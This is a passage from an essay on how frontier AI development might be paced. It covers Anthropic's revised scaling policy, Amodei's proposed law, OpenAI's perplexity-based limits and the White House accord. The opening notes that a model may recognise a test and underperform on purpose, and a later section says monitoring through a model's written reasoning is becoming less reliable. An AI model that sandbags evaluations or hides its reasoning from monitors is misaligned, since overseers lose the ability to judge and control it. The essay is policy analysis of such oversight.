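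A promise to pause can fail if any part of it is weak. The company may decide that doing twice as well isn't "much better", or the model may recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Sometimes nobody knows how to build the safeguard, so the promise requires an open-ended stop and the company will be under heavy pressure to rewrite it.

### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, as the first policy of this kind. The policy sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level a model had reached. To avoid missing a threshold between tests, it would test again whenever the computing power used to train its models, adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold.

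In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of its safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to pause.

The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

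In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Instead, it promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

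Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that without firm thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The security argument is also weaker than it looks. If no company can protect a very dangerous model from theft, that is a reason not to build one yet, which is what the original pledge required.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is the one the older chemist put to George, and it has some force. But leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a "significant" lead means six months, Anthropic will hardly ever have to pause. Its decision in November to delay its next model shows that a company can hold back without a pledge, but nobody outside could have predicted that decision from the policy. Anthropic also told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines",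 as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Other companies have also left themselves room to change their commitments in response to rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

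OpenAI's exception is the narrowest, because it applies only if a rival has released something dangerous. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic may go ahead when a rival is only close behind. Google DeepMind's exception is the loosest, because it doesn't specify what a rival must do or how far Google may then relax its rules. When every company has such an exception, one careless release can free all the others from their promises. Companies in an assurance game would do better with a shared rule that none of them can leave so easily.

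### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,134 employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted governments to make such a rule possible, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

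The signatories made a modest request for the means to set a limit or slow down. They did not set a limit themselves or ask anyone to slow down immediately. Those means would include reliable ways to measure a model and to check what a data centre is training. People can support this whether or not they think AI is already too dangerous.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could begin with rules for its own companies and seek an international agreement later. They add that domestic rules would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American ones. They drew up their proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

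### Amodei's proposed law

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he outlined a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes in some detail:

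- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as the company describes.
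- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- An agency could stop models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh observes that powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train. A government could stop a model before anyone had built it, even if it posed no immediate danger. This is a much larger power than recalling a faulty product.

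The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. It would slow research far more than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Suppose again that a company trains four models a year, each of which makes research 25% faster than the last. If it waited 60 days each time, it would lose about 48 days of research a year, or 13%. If it waited 90 days, it would lose 72 days, or 20%, because it would nearly always be working with the model before the newest one.

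The rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might try to avoid it by advancing in many small steps. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A computing limit is easier to check from outside, since chips can be counted, but it applies equally to careful and careless companies, and better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Thresholds avoid both problems only if the tests are good.

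Anthropic had published a fuller framework in June. The Decoder reports that the framework would require companies to report on risks at least every six months and disclose serious incidents within 15 days. Companies that made false statements would face civil penalties. Each company would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

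According to NDTV Profit, Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China. The easiest would be a ban on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons. Countries might then require safety assessments before release, limit AI's ability to improve itself, and finally restrict the overall pace of development. He thinks the first two are more achievable. A government has little to gain from letting criminals use its models to make such weapons, but one that secretly broke a limit on pace might gain a decisive military advantage.

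### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff can see how the company trained a model and what it used the model for, whereas a tester who receives the finished model learns only what it does in tests. NDTV Profit reports that reviewers could publish their findings independently, with some limits for confidentiality and security.

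Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators as well. thezvi praises both companies for this but complains that evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised.

Bank examiners have a legal right to be inside the bank, whereas METR's researchers are guests whom Anthropic could ask to leave. Yet legal access didn't prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found serious weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who discovers that a company has broken its 14-day rule can report it, but someone else needs the power to act on the report.

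### Why competitors can't simply agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have to keep using older ones, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel.

A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument and ruled the ban illegal. AI companies could argue that their case is different, but they would have reason to worry about losing.

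Each company may still decide on its own to wait, and companies may generally lobby together for a law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to NDTV Profit, he suggests that governments could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The exemptions would need to be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss delays could easily discuss prices too. A law like the one he proposed in November would mostly avoid the problem, since companies would not need an agreement with their rivals to comply with it.

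### Limits tied to perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* a way to measure those limits.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

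Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that cube root, so it is 4. The model predicts as well as someone who guesses among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

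Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model in this example, 0.69 for the second and 0 for a perfect one. If OpenAI's figures follow this convention, they mean the following:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing important new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
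| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The changes look small, but they came with large changes in ability that nobody had predicted. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a score they won't exceed until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, so one such improvement would be a method to replace it. He thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

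Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. Models soon get nearly full marks on ordinary tests, which then stop showing progress, but they can still improve on perplexity. A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop before it reaches a limit.

Perplexity's worst fault is that it measures only the pretrained model. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

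Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. Another splits the word into "un", "believ" and "able" and gives each piece a probability of 1/2. Its perplexity is 2, although it also gave the whole word a probability of 1/8. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total bits by the length of the text. Both models then score 0.25, or 3 bits divided by 12 letters.

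The score also depends on the choice of text. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, so a model tested on code will look better. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text in the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819.

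Companies now want low scores on the test, but a binding limit would also give those close to it a reason to want higher ones. A company could raise its score by choosing a text that its model predicts badly, so an independent body would have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and said OpenAI also wants broader, evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

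Constantin notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a limit that rises only when developers prove their safeguards still binds them until then. But somebody has to judge the proof, and OpenAI had an answer three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting how fast capability could grow each year and creating an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, to inspect the most powerful systems.

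### The White House accord

President Trump preferred to leave safety to the companies. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", he told reporters on 29 September, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. That day he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

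The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They will also hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the principle behind the accord, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a significant positive step".

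The accord's four commitments are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they include no common auditor or testing method. They also set no capability threshold, so a company could honour all four without having to stop. But the accord does commit Meta and xAI to outside audits, and the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

The proposals differ most in who would enforce them:

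| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What happens on breach | Firms and countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each company | Mostly the company | Bad publicity | Companies may relax their rules if rivals go ahead |
| Employees' letter | Left open | Asks for new tools | Left open | Seeks an international effort |
| Amodei's law | Congress and an agency | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency can block training or release | Export controls and talks with China |
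| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers together | Left open | Left open | Invites every frontier developer, with no plan for refusals |
| White House accord | Nobody | An auditor each company engages | No legal penalty | Covers only the signatories |

### Whether large companies would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's law would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, because only established companies can afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

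The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* acknowledges that this spares start-ups but warns that if only a few organisations qualify as assessors, a growing company could run out of money while it waits for an appointment. The bill would have government auditors study the assessor market every year, which should at least reveal such a shortage.

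A capability limit is also an odd way for a leading company to protect itself, since the leader reaches the limit first and everyone else can then catch up. The danger of regulatory capture is greater in the details. OpenAI proposed its own framework in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specifies preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, much more fully than thresholds or assessors. A company could therefore escape state laws before a working federal system had replaced them. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with that law.

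### Who would control the regulator

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can stop any training run could punish a company for its politics or favour one whose executives are friendly with the president.

Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. The order against Fable 5 shows that the government already has a crude way to block a model, and a law that required published reasons and allowed appeals could restrain its use. The FRONTIER Act would let companies challenge emergency orders, though with limited court review at first. But courts are slow, and a company that wins its appeal after nine months may already have lost its market.

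### Whether companies can police themselves

Defenders of voluntary rules can point out that the 2026 pauses happened without a law, and that companies know their own systems best. Companies can also change a voluntary rule within weeks when they learn something, while Congress might take years to change a law.

Anthropic used that flexibility to drop its strongest promise. Even Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi doubts that the law would do much better without strong enforcement. He argues that a company could satisfy the rules with a risk report that contains little information, and notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate safety framework for California's AI law alongside the policy it actually follows.

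An outside assessor whom the company can't choose or dismiss would help, as would penalties larger than the profit from going ahead. Neither is likely soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Parekh points out that any bill still needs the president's signature.

### Whether only a full stop would do

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, considers all of this too weak. He wrote in response to Amodei's essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

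One clear advantage of a permanent ban over a series of thresholds is that developers would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. With thresholds, they would have billions of dollars at stake each time they approached one, and a strong incentive to argue that their safeguards were good enough.

Amodei replies that a stop would let authoritarian states build AI first and would give up its benefits. The first objection doesn't apply to a ban that every country obeyed, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support one. The second depends on what the ban covers. If it covered only systems beyond human control, people could keep using today's AI to design drugs and find software flaws, but they would lose whatever a more powerful system might have discovered.

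Casar's ban would still need a test for when an AI is too powerful to control, inspectors to apply it, and a way to deal with countries that refuse. These are largely the tools the employees asked for in July, so supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing have reason to work on them together.
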